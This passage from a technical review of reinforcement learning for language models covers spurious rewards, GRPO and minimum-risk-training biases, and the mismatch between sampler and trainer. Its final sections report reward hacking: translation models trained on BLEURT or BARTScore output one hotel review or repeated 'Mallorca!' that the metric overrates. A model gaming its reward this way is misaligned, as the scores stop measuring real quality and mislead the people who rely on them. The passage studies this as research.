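With the constant reward, the score was exactly 20.35, the same as the pretrained model's. Training had made the model worse, so presumably no later checkpoint beat the starting point on the development data. With a learning rate ten times smaller, training with the constant reward gained 0.09 BLEU. Self-training, in which the model learns from its own translations as if they were references, gained 0.1. Training on the new sentences is therefore not enough to explain the improvement.

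The token probabilities are also evidence against peakiness as the cause. The constant reward, which carries no information about quality, raised the average probability of the most likely token by 0.52, more than the BLEU reward with a baseline did (0.43). But the model became more confident in the wrong words, since the average probability of the reference token fell by 0.12. The BLEU reward with a baseline raised it by 0.10.

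### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ mainly in how much the model had left to learn. Choshen and colleagues gave rewards on WMT15 sentences, which the model had already trained on with reference translations. Kiegeland and Kreutzer got similarly small gains when they also reused training data, and large gains only when the rewards carried information about an unfamiliar kind of text.

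This would also explain why a baseline had opposite effects. If a gain comes from the push that every sampled translation receives, a baseline abolishes it. If it comes from the differences between better and worse translations, a baseline makes them easier to learn from, as in the new domain, where it added 1.9 BLEU. (The baselines were not identical, since Choshen and colleagues subtracted a constant and Kiegeland and Kreutzer a running average.)

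In a familiar domain, training with a constant reward gained 0.41 points in Choshen and colleagues' study but 0.01 in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's. The learning rates may explain the difference, because a higher rate lets the model drift further. Choshen and colleagues used 0.005 and Kiegeland and Kreutzer used 0.00001, though with different schedules. Choshen and colleagues also used development BLEU to decide when to stop. If they kept the best checkpoint, they would have favoured drift that happened to raise BLEU, even under a constant reward. Their constant-reward result therefore casts serious doubt on whether the reward caused their own half-point gain, or similar gains elsewhere, but it does not show that translation models can't learn from rewards.

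### Coin tosses as rewards

The same puzzle returned in 2025 with much bigger numbers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO and several kinds of reward. These are the gains in percentage points on MATH-500 and on the AIME 2024 competition problems:

| A response earns 1 if | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
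| --- | --- | --- |
| its answer is correct | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| its answer matches a wrong answer that the model often gives | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| it puts an answer in the requested box | +13.8 | +10.3 |

A constant reward gives every response in a GRPO group an advantage of zero, so a coin toss is the right control. Random rewards produce updates, but these are equally likely to raise or lower a response's probability regardless of its quality, so the first step is still zero on average. The formula for verifier noise also predicts no learning, since $J=1-0.5-0.5=0$. Shao and colleagues got similar gains with reward probabilities of 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7, though at different speeds.

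Rewarding wrong answers can still encourage useful behavior, because the model can match a wrong answer only by finishing its solution and stating a plausible answer in a readable form. A reward assigned by coin toss doesn't depend on whether the model does either.

The effect depended heavily on the model. Shao and colleagues trained eight more models, and most of those from the Llama and OLMo families stayed level or got worse under spurious rewards. The OLMo models improved significantly only when rewarded for correct answers. Two published methods, one that rewards agreement with a majority vote and one that trains on a single problem, did as well as rewarding correct answers on Qwen models but often produced no improvement on others.

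### Did clipping do it?

Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code in its solutions, although nothing runs the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, and those without it 28.0 percent. During training with spurious rewards, the share of solutions with code rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent. This increase can explain only part of the improvement. At those accuracies, even going from 65 percent to 100 percent would raise the model's score from 49.4 to 60.9, a gain of 11.5 points, which is about half the gain from random rewards.

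Shao and colleagues argue in the 2026 revision of their paper that GRPO's clipping strengthens such habits. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains how this could work. Random pushes on a token's probability normally cancel out, but once the probability passes a clipping limit, only pushes back towards its starting value take effect. A token that started at 0.5 can be pulled back from either limit, but one that started at 0.85 can never reach its upper limit, so clipping can only pull it up. Clipping therefore favours tokens that were already very likely.

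In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) switched clipping off to test whether it caused the gains from random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often still improved without clipping, and it sometimes declined with clipping on. Clipping never affected more than 0.2 percent of tokens. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, so the gains did not depend on the model's output distribution becoming more concentrated either.

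They also calculated that, with their settings, the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This is weaker evidence than the runs, because the unclipped part is mostly noise that cancels over time, while a small bias can add up over hundreds of steps. The runs are stronger evidence because clipping can't be necessary for the improvement if the model improves without it.

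### Memorized problems and bad habits

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the test problems. They gave it the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6 percent of them. It also gave the right answer to 53.6 percent of these unfinished problems. The corresponding figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On a version of LiveMathBench released after the Qwen model, Qwen reproduced no problems and answered 2 percent correctly, so good guessing alone does not explain its success on MATH-500.

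Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and trained the model on those. Correct rewards brought steady gains, and the trained model eventually did better than the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. With random rewards, training was unstable and any gains were small, fading as the calculations grew from five steps to ten. Rewarding errors made performance collapse. This is good evidence that random rewards are no substitute for correct ones. It is less conclusive about memorization, because long decimal calculations differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new. The researchers also had to reward answers for being close, since the model rarely got one exactly right.

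The original experiments are consistent with this. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, Shao and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers worked clearly better than the other rewards, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports signs of memorization in Qwen3-8B as well, but none in Llama or OLMo. On LiveMathBench, spurious rewards improved accuracy slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. The paper attributes this gain to factors such as a more standard solution layout.

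Prompt format may explain some of the improvement. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models do much worse on MATH-500 when questions use the official chat format, which those models had not learned to use. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the models already had without that format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the original paper, reports that adding suitable but irrelevant text to the prompt raises the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reward training should at least beat methods that need no training, such as showing the model a few worked examples, before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

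Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, measured the role of format by rewarding any answer that a mathematics program could read, right or wrong. The scores are averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023:

| Model | Before training | Format reward | Correctness reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 |
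| OctoThinker-8B (based on Llama) | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 |

For the smaller Qwen model, the format reward achieved 91 percent of the gain from correct answers. For OctoThinker it achieved 59 percent, and for Mathstral 44. Most of the Qwen model's improvement came in the first 15 steps or so, after which the format reward stopped helping. (Differences of a point or two mean little here. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more right answer raises the three-test average by 1.1 points.)

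If a model has memorized an answer but often formats it incorrectly, a small change in formatting can raise its score sharply. But format rewards carry information, so results obtained with them still don't explain how random rewards could improve the formatting.

### Stronger models and lucky runs

Chen and colleagues propose that strong models benefit from random rewards because most of their responses are already right, so the rewards go to wrong ones less often. They offer some evidence for this. A Llama model previously trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much.

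Their mathematics does not explain the gains, however. For a group of $G$ responses with $n_c$ correct ones, they define the damage as the advantage that correct responses should have received in total, minus what they did receive. The expected damage from coin tosses is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 responses, the formula gives 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Perfect rewards would give the correct responses those same total advantages, so coin-toss rewards remove the entire signal on average. The formula can explain why random rewards harm a strong model less, but not why the model improves. The Llama experiment does not rule out memorization either, since Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both the original Llama model and its teacher showed signs of having seen MATH-500.

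The best evidence that random rewards can work without memorized answers comes from Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They took saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training and trained each one on newly generated school-level arithmetic problems:

| Version of the model | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
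| Early in pretraining | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pretraining | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Shortly after a switch to more task-focused data | not given here | +26.8 |

The last figure comes from a model that started at 13.5 percent. The gain comes from four of its eight runs, which reached between 59 and 77.5 percent. Results also varied widely across twelve versions from this later stage. The mean change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 for only three of them. This variation may be why Shao and colleagues saw no such benefit in the finished OLMo-2 model.

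Mao and colleagues then gave two versions the same responses and the same random rewards. The later version gained 4.5 points on average from one set of responses and 13.7 from another, while the earlier one gained 0.6 and 2.9. So the share of correct responses in the training data, on which Chen and colleagues base their account, cannot be the whole explanation. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23 percent.

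These results suggest that a small change in behavior can greatly raise some models' scores, and that random updates sometimes make that change by chance. It is still unclear exactly what changes. Averages are a fairer measure than the best runs, because picking the best of 32 runs by test score uses the correct answers even when the rewards are random. At the end of pretraining, the averages were 79.5 points for correct rewards and 4.3 for random ones.

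Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the spurious gains unresolved. Clipping seems unnecessary for the gains, and memorization cannot explain gains on new problems, though it probably inflated the MATH-500 results. Oertell and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to details of the algorithms and the evaluation.

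### Controls that could settle it

A convincing study has to compare the real reward with one that carries no information, and the right control depends on the algorithm. For REINFORCE without a baseline, a constant reward tests whether reinforcing any output is enough to produce the improvement. For GRPO, the control has to be a random reward. The control run needs the same number of steps, the same rule for choosing a checkpoint, and as much learning-rate tuning as the run with the real reward, because Kiegeland and Kreutzer's constant reward did harm at one learning rate and had almost no effect at another. Gupta and Joshi also recommend a format reward, which shows how much of a gain comes from presentation.

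On MATH-500, correct rewards raised the score by 29.1 points, 7.7 more than random rewards did. The difference measures how much the information in the reward added to the final score, for that model and that test. Correctness may have caused more than 7.7 points of the gain, because both kinds of training could have fixed the same bad habits in different ways. It is also useful to test the untrained model with a well-chosen prompt, which can remove some of those habits before training starts.

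The test problems should be newer than the model or freshly generated, and hard enough to leave room for improvement. Asking the model to complete truncated problems is a simple check for memorization, though it can miss cases where the model learned a problem's answer but not its exact wording. The study should also include several model families, preferably with different training data, because many published methods worked on Qwen but failed on other models.

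Each setting, including the controls, needs several seeds. If a random reward succeeds in half of all runs, as it did for one of the OLMo versions, three seeds have a one in eight chance of all failing and the same chance of all succeeding. Reporting every run would reveal such a mix of successes and failures.

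## Update rules that do not maximize the intended reward

On average, REINFORCE follows the gradient of the expected reward. Researchers often modify it to make training steadier or reduce computation, but some of these modifications also change the objective. A modified method can then converge smoothly and raise test scores, yet converge to a policy that does not have the highest expected reward. Examples include GRPO and minimum risk training, which has long been popular in translation.

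### Minimum risk training

Minimum risk training samples a set $S$ of translations for each sentence, usually without duplicates, and compares them only with one another. Each translation gets a share

$$Q(y)=\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'\in S}p_\theta(y'\mid x)^\alpha}$$

and training maximizes $\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,R(x,y)$. (The original version minimizes a loss, the "risk", which amounts to the same thing.) Renormalizing makes the shares add up to 1, although the samples are a tiny fraction of all possible translations.

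The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the shares depend on the model's probabilities. Suppose one translation is a million times as probable as another. At $\alpha=1$ its share is almost 1, while at $\alpha=0.005$ the two shares are 0.517 and 0.483. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* found that the choice of $\alpha$ was critical. A value of 0.005 worked best, 0.1 lowered BLEU dramatically, and 0.0001 was also worse.

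The gradient is

$$\alpha\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)\,\big(R(x,y)-\bar R\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad \bar R=\sum_{y\in S}Q(y)R(x,y)$$

so the method has a built-in baseline, the share-weighted average reward of the samples. But the weights $Q(y)$ distort the average update, because sampling already makes likely texts appear more often.

### A counterexample with three outcomes

Choshen and colleagues constructed a small example in which the method misses the best policy. A model with one adjustable parameter $\theta$, between 0 and 0.5, produces one of three texts:

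| Text | Probability | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | $\theta$ | 1 |
| b | $2\theta^2$ | 0 |
| c | $1-\theta-2\theta^2$ | 0.5 |

The expected reward is $0.5+0.5\theta-\theta^2$, which peaks at $\theta=0.25$. Raising $\theta$ makes both a and b more common, and beyond 0.25 the extra b lowers the expected reward more than the extra a raises it.

Now apply minimum risk training with two samples and $\alpha=1$. If the samples are identical, nothing changes. If they differ, the push on $\theta$ works out as the unbiased push, the one with a leave-one-out baseline, multiplied by $2Q_1Q_2$, where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the two shares. At $\theta=0.25$ this gives:

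| Samples | How often | Unbiased push on $\theta$ | Multiplier | Actual push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a and b | 6% | −2.0 | 0.44 | −0.89 |
| a and c | 31% | +1.8 | 0.41 | +0.73 |
| b and c | 16% | −2.8 | 0.28 | −0.78 |
| The same text twice | 47% | 0 | | 0 |
| Average | | 0 | | +0.05 |

The unbiased pushes cancel at the peak. But the multiplier shrinks as the shares become more unequal, and b and c have the most unequal shares. The method therefore gives too little weight to the pair that pushes $\theta$ down hardest, and $\theta$ rises until it settles near 0.295.

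In this example, the expected reward ends only slightly lower, at 0.5605 instead of 0.5625. Choshen and colleagues point out that rescaling the parameter can put the two settings arbitrarily far apart, but this would not change either reward. The example also depends on $\alpha=1$. At the usual value of 0.005, all three multipliers are almost exactly 0.5, so the pushes cancel again and $\theta$ settles very close to 0.25. When the shares are nearly equal, minimum risk training is close to an ordinary policy gradient with the group's mean reward as the baseline.

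Two differences remain in practice. Removing duplicates gives less weight to texts that the model samples often, and some implementations add the reference translation to the samples, although the model did not produce it. The reference can supply a good translation that the model would never have sampled. It can also destabilize training, according to work that Choshen and colleagues cite, because it may be too unlike anything the model would generate.

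Practitioners kept using minimum risk training because its results were good. With 100 samples per sentence, *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* reported gains over cross-entropy training of up to 7.2 BLEU on Chinese–English, 1.4 on English–French and 1.6 on English–German. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations, two people preferred minimum risk training in about 54 percent of cases and cross-entropy in about 23 percent. *Lexicons and Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) adopted the method within a year, with 20 samples, and *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) still used it. Minimum risk training also did better than REINFORCE in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's new-domain experiment. The proof by Choshen and colleagues removes a theoretical guarantee but gives little reason to expect bad translations.

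### How GRPO changes the weight of a question

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a single right answer among eight gets an advantage of 2.65, while four right answers among eight get 1 each. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, called this a difficulty bias because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), leaves out the division.

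The advantages make the bias look larger than it is, since a single right answer has to balance seven wrong ones. The formula of Bay and Yearick for the size of the whole update gives a fairer comparison:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer in GRPO | Update size, GRPO | Update size, Dr. GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
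| 7 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

When only one of the sampled answers to a question is correct, GRPO makes an update 66 percent as large as when the answers are evenly split between right and wrong. Under Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, the update is 44 percent as large. Bay and Yearick calculate that, over the Big-Math problems, very easy and very hard problems contribute 24.7 percent of the gradient with this division and 13.9 percent without it.

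Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what GRPO maximizes instead of average accuracy. For 0-or-1 rewards and large groups, it is the average over questions of

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

where $p$ is the chance of a right answer. Raising $p$ from 1 to 11 percent adds 0.48 to this objective, while raising it from 50 to 60 percent adds 0.20. Average accuracy would count the two improvements equally.

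Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer this objective to plain accuracy, but they don't think the difference is fundamental either. Both objectives increase with $p$, so a model that always answers correctly maximizes both. The choice matters when a model can't get every question right and has to improve on some at the expense of others. Extra weight on hard questions may help. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO continued to improve on the hardest problems where Dr. GRPO stalled.

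Another distortion appears if one looks only at groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, any group of eight answers with at least one success has a mean reward of at least 0.125, so the baseline is much too high. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it. The error is less serious than it sounds because the update without the division, averaged over all groups, including those with no successes, is still proportional to the true gradient.

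### When the division changes the best answer

With right-or-wrong rewards, the division changes how much weight each question gets but not which answers are best. With other rewards, it can also change which answers are best. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to forecast events that are partly random. The model states a probability, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. On average, this reward is highest when the forecast equals the true probability.

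When an event has a true probability of 70 percent and a group of forecasts is close to that value, each extra percentage point in a forecast raises the reward by about 0.014 if the event happens and lowers it by about 0.033 if it doesn't. Weighted by how often each outcome occurs, the two effects cancel ($0.7\times0.014\approx0.3\times0.033$), so the forecast stays where it is.

All forecasts in a group face the same outcome, so GRPO divides by one standard deviation when the event happens and by another when it doesn't. The second standard deviation is larger in the same proportion as the penalty, 0.033 to 0.014. After the division, the upward push has weight 0.7 and the downward push only 0.3. This imbalance persists at higher forecasts, so training drives the forecast towards certainty.

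In a simulation with known probabilities, GRPO did end at the most extreme forecasts available. Bereket and Leskovec then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The average gap between its forecasts and the observed frequencies was 0.292 with GRPO and 0.036 without the division. Yes-or-no accuracy was about the same, at 67 and 68 percent, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

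*AlphaBet* (2026), which trained a forecasting agent, left out the division for this reason and showed that dividing can also flatten forecasts or shift probability between outcomes. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) found a similar effect with a bonus for diverse answers. The division shifted the final balance between two answers by up to 0.19, and trained 9-billion-parameter models ended within 0.01 of the calculated values.

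### Cheaper mistakes in longer answers

GRPO also divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token answer and −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. This affects the average update as if the longer answer had earned a better reward. Among right answers, the bias favours short ones.

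Liu and colleagues found the same division by response length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, though PPO's formula does not include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where all sequences have the same length and the division does no harm. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead.

When Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on mathematics problems with GRPO, its answers grew longer even after the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter, with similar accuracy. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by answer length and the division by the standard deviation of rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Still, the standard deviation is the same for every answer in a group, so it is a less likely cause of longer wrong answers.

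This result matters because many researchers had taken longer answers as a sign that models were learning to reason. The best-known example was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with rewards directly after pretraining. Liu and colleagues argue that part of such growth may come from the length bias. Their own measurements give only weak support for this in R1-Zero's case. Its wrong answers averaged 8,206 characters and its right ones 4,965, a ratio of 1.65. For the base model the ratio was already 1.67, so right and wrong answers had both grown about eightfold. The length bias alone should have raised the ratio. (The figures exclude answers cut off at the length limit, which may hide some of the growth in wrong ones.)

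Later comparisons disagree about how much the two divisions matter. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) changed them one at a time on a 1-billion-parameter model. Removing both raised accuracy from 52.6 percent to 52.9 and 54.4 percent in two runs, a gain no larger than the spread between runs. However, those runs lasted only 80 steps, and a length bias would need time to build up. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes the gradients noisier. *VL Norm* (2025) proposes a length weighting designed to keep the gradient unbiased with as little noise as possible.

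Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, tested common techniques on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Not dividing by the standard deviation helped when most rewards in a group were the same, as with easy questions. Their preferred method subtracts the group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which keeps the size of updates steady without favouring particular questions within the batch. It also gives every token equal weight, which helped base models but did little for models already trained to follow instructions.

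### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Even an unbiased formula gives biased updates if the rollouts come from a different distribution than it assumes. Large training systems use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. This makes training off-policy, meaning the model learns from text that a different policy produced. GRPO's clipping does not correct this mismatch if the training program computes both probabilities in the ratio.

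Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the training and inference programs token by token. In an ordinary model, the differences were small and looked like rounding errors. A mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, also showed occasional large differences. In such a model, a tiny error can change which subnetworks process a token, which affects every later layer.

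*LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that training collapses often began with a few tokens, or just one, that had a probability above 0.4 in the sampler but as little as 0.01 in the trainer. The average difference for the other tokens in the same text was about 0.001. The trainer gives such a token a low probability, so the gradient on its logit is 0.99 times the advantage, close to the maximum. Batches with more of these tokens also had larger gradients and higher entropy. Strict filtering kept them out of training.

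The standard correction is importance weighting, which multiplies each token's gradient by

$$k=\frac{p_{\text{trainer}}}{p_{\text{sampler}}}$$

A token with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.4 gets a weight of 0.025, which nearly removes it, while reversing the two probabilities gives a weight of 40. Yu and colleagues found that weights above 1 accounted for 99.96 percent of the variance in the weights of a trained mixture-of-experts model. Token weights also leave part of the mismatch uncorrected, because they ignore how likely each program was to produce the preceding text. A full correction multiplies the ratios of all tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, so a few rollouts would dominate the update.

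### What the corrections cost

Most corrections accept some bias to avoid such extreme weights. Truncated importance sampling caps them at a fixed value, and IcePop ignores tokens whose weight falls outside a fixed range. Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) replaces GRPO's token ratios with one ratio for the whole rollout:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

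GSPO's ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so a single ratio of 40 among 1,000 tokens raises it only to about 1.004. Verma credits GSPO with stopping collapses in mixture-of-experts models. But taking the root also shrinks real differences between the two policies, so the ratio no longer corrects the average gradient exactly.

Another approach is to make the two programs agree more closely. Qi and colleagues, whom Yu and colleagues cite, use the number format FP16 throughout. FP16 takes up as much memory as the usual BF16 and represents numbers more finely, but its range is much narrower, so very small gradients can round to zero unless the software rescales them. Finer rounding also does not guarantee that both programs choose the same subnetworks. Routing replay guarantees this, but it has to record the choices made during sampling.

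Yu and colleagues propose a cap that depends on the token's probability $p$ in the trainer:

$$\min\big(k,\;1+\lambda(1-p)\big)$$

The new cap was chosen because the same disagreement between trainer and sampler affects the weights of likely and unlikely tokens very differently. If the trainer's odds for a token are three times the sampler's, the weight is 2.8 when the trainer's probability is $p=0.1$ but only 1.02 when it is $p=0.99$. A fixed cap of 2 would apply to the first weight but not the second. The new cap, with $\lambda=2.3$, treats both as equally unusual. It requires the sampler's recorded probabilities but no extra pass through the model.

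They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school-level mathematics and averaged accuracy over five benchmarks and three runs:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reward training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token weights | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| Fixed cap | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
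| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
| FP16 | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| Probability-dependent cap | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

The new cap scored highest on all three models, but its lead over the next-best method was at most 0.7 points, and scores often varied by that much between runs. GSPO did well on two models, but on the third it erased the gain from training. The uncorrected runs also improved on average, so the table is better evidence about ordinary losses of accuracy than about preventing collapse.

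Careless corrections did far more harm than making no correction. On the smallest model, a fixed cap of 1.13 lowered average accuracy to 8.9 percent, and giving the new method a lower limit on its weights reduced it to 6.0 percent. A lower limit restores influence to tokens whose probability the sampler greatly overestimated, and *LongCat-Next* associates such tokens with collapse.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows during training along with gradient noise, so it is not a fixed rounding error. Its remedy is to lower the learning rate when answers suddenly get longer on average, which it identifies as an early sign of instability. This method kept training stable and reached a higher peak score than importance weighting, though each step after the reduction changes the model less.

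## Translation rewards that rise while translations get worse

Even when an update rule maximizes the reward, the translations improve only if the reward measures their quality. In 2016, Google's researchers added a stage of reward training to its new neural translation system. BLEU went up, but human raters did not find the translations any better. According to *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (Shu, Yoo and Ha, 2021), such reports limited the use of reward training in industry.

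BLEU scores can diverge from translation quality. BLEU can miss wrong words that change the meaning, and it can give nearly the same score to a translation with its phrases in a different order. It is also least informative about good systems. Shu and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis which found that, among the few best systems in a 2019 competition, almost every automatic metric had a zero or negative correlation with human ratings.

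Learned metrics were designed to measure translation quality more accurately by predicting human ratings directly, and they usually match those ratings better than BLEU does. But their developers fitted them to ordinary translations, and they may be less reliable on the unusual texts that reward training can lead a model to produce.

### When BLEU and BLEURT disagree

BLEURT is a learned metric that scores a translation against a reference. It was trained on synthetic examples and then on human ratings from WMT, an annual translation competition. Shu and colleagues used it as the reward for four models that translate into English. Each model generated ten candidates per sentence by beam search, and the update raised the model's score for the candidate with the highest BLEURT rating relative to its score for the one with the lowest.

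| Language pair | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German–English | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian–English | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian–English | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese–English | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

On Japanese–English translation, BLEURT rose by 31 percent while BLEU fell by 8 points. A BLEU drop that large would normally mean a much worse system, so at least one of the two scores had to be misleading.

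Three crowdworkers judged each of 50 pairs of translations, one from the original model and one from the reward-trained model. In Japanese–English, the reward-trained model won 26 percent of comparisons on adequacy (how well a translation preserves the meaning) and lost 29 percent. It won 24 percent and lost 22 percent on fluency, and won 22 percent and lost 20 percent on coverage (whether anything is missing). Each of these differences amounts to one or two sentences out of 50.

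The translations were neither much worse nor clearly better, as the fall in BLEU and the rise in BLEURT had respectively suggested. BLEU probably fell because the model had reworded so much. The new translations differed from the old ones by 12.3 tokens on average, in sentences of about 26 words. Describing BLEURT's increase as 31 percent makes it sound larger than it was, because the scale has no natural zero. The increase was 0.048, a tenth of the standard deviation among individual translations.

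The human judgements, which cover three language pairs, are too few to show which metric is the better reward. Workers preferred the BLEURT-trained models to the original models by 24 to 22 on adequacy and 23 to 17 on coverage, with a tie on fluency. Models trained on a smoothed version of BLEU did slightly better against the originals, winning 26 to 16 on adequacy. But when workers compared the two reward-trained systems directly, they preferred BLEURT's on adequacy, 27 to 23. Most workers could not read the source language and judged mainly by the reference, so they might have missed errors in the reference itself.

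Shu and colleagues also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply and BLEU had fallen. They considered 25 better than the original model's, 10 about equal and 5 worse. This is decent evidence that the model had not simply learned to write nonsense that BLEURT overrates. However, they noticed an odd weakness in BLEURT, whose score for a sentence about a basketball coach changed considerably when one wrong surname was replaced with another.

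### One hotel review for hundreds of sentences

All four of those models translated into English. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* tested six directions, three of them out of English, and some of these runs collapsed. The researchers first trained ordinary translation models on reference translations, then applied minimum risk training with one metric at a time as the reward. The table shows how three English–German scores had changed by the time each reward peaked.

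| Metric used as the reward | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE | +21.7% | −39.1% | −4.3% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

(COMET scores can be negative, which is how they can fall by more than 100 percent. COMET and UniTE are learned metrics like BLEURT. BERTScore matches the words of the translation and the reference by their meaning in context, and BARTScore uses the probability that a language model gives to a text.)

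The model trained on BLEURT had stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same clumsy German hotel review, which praises the location and the helpful staff. For another 386, it produced the same review with only the capitalization of one letter changed. BLEURT gives the review 0.87 when the reference is "123", 0.90 when it is "a", and 0.83 when it is "May the sunshine always be with you." The researchers call it a universal translation because it scores well against any reference.

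The damage was measured by the entropy of the outputs. The 3,003 reference translations have an entropy of 11.55 bits, so nearly all of them are different. The model's outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, about as much variety as 96 equally common sentences would have.

BARTScore had a universal translation too. A German–English model trained with it as the reward translated 141 test sentences as the same string, "Mallorca!" repeated many times, and 137 others as a slightly shorter string. A variant of BARTScore instead had universal suffixes, which a model could add to a correct translation without lowering its score.

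*BLEURT Has Universal Translations* traces the hotel review to the training data. The English–German corpus contains many similar hotel reviews, so the translation model can easily produce one whatever the input. Reward training can then reinforce that output if the metric overrates it. BLEURT's developers also took its human-rated examples from translation data and added synthetic ones, and the paper suggests that BLEURT's training data has the same imbalance. This is a conjecture, since nobody retrained the translation model or BLEURT without the hotel reviews. For BARTScore, the suspected cause is the metric's design. It gives higher scores to text that a language model can easily predict, and the tenth "Mallorca!" in a row is highly predictable.

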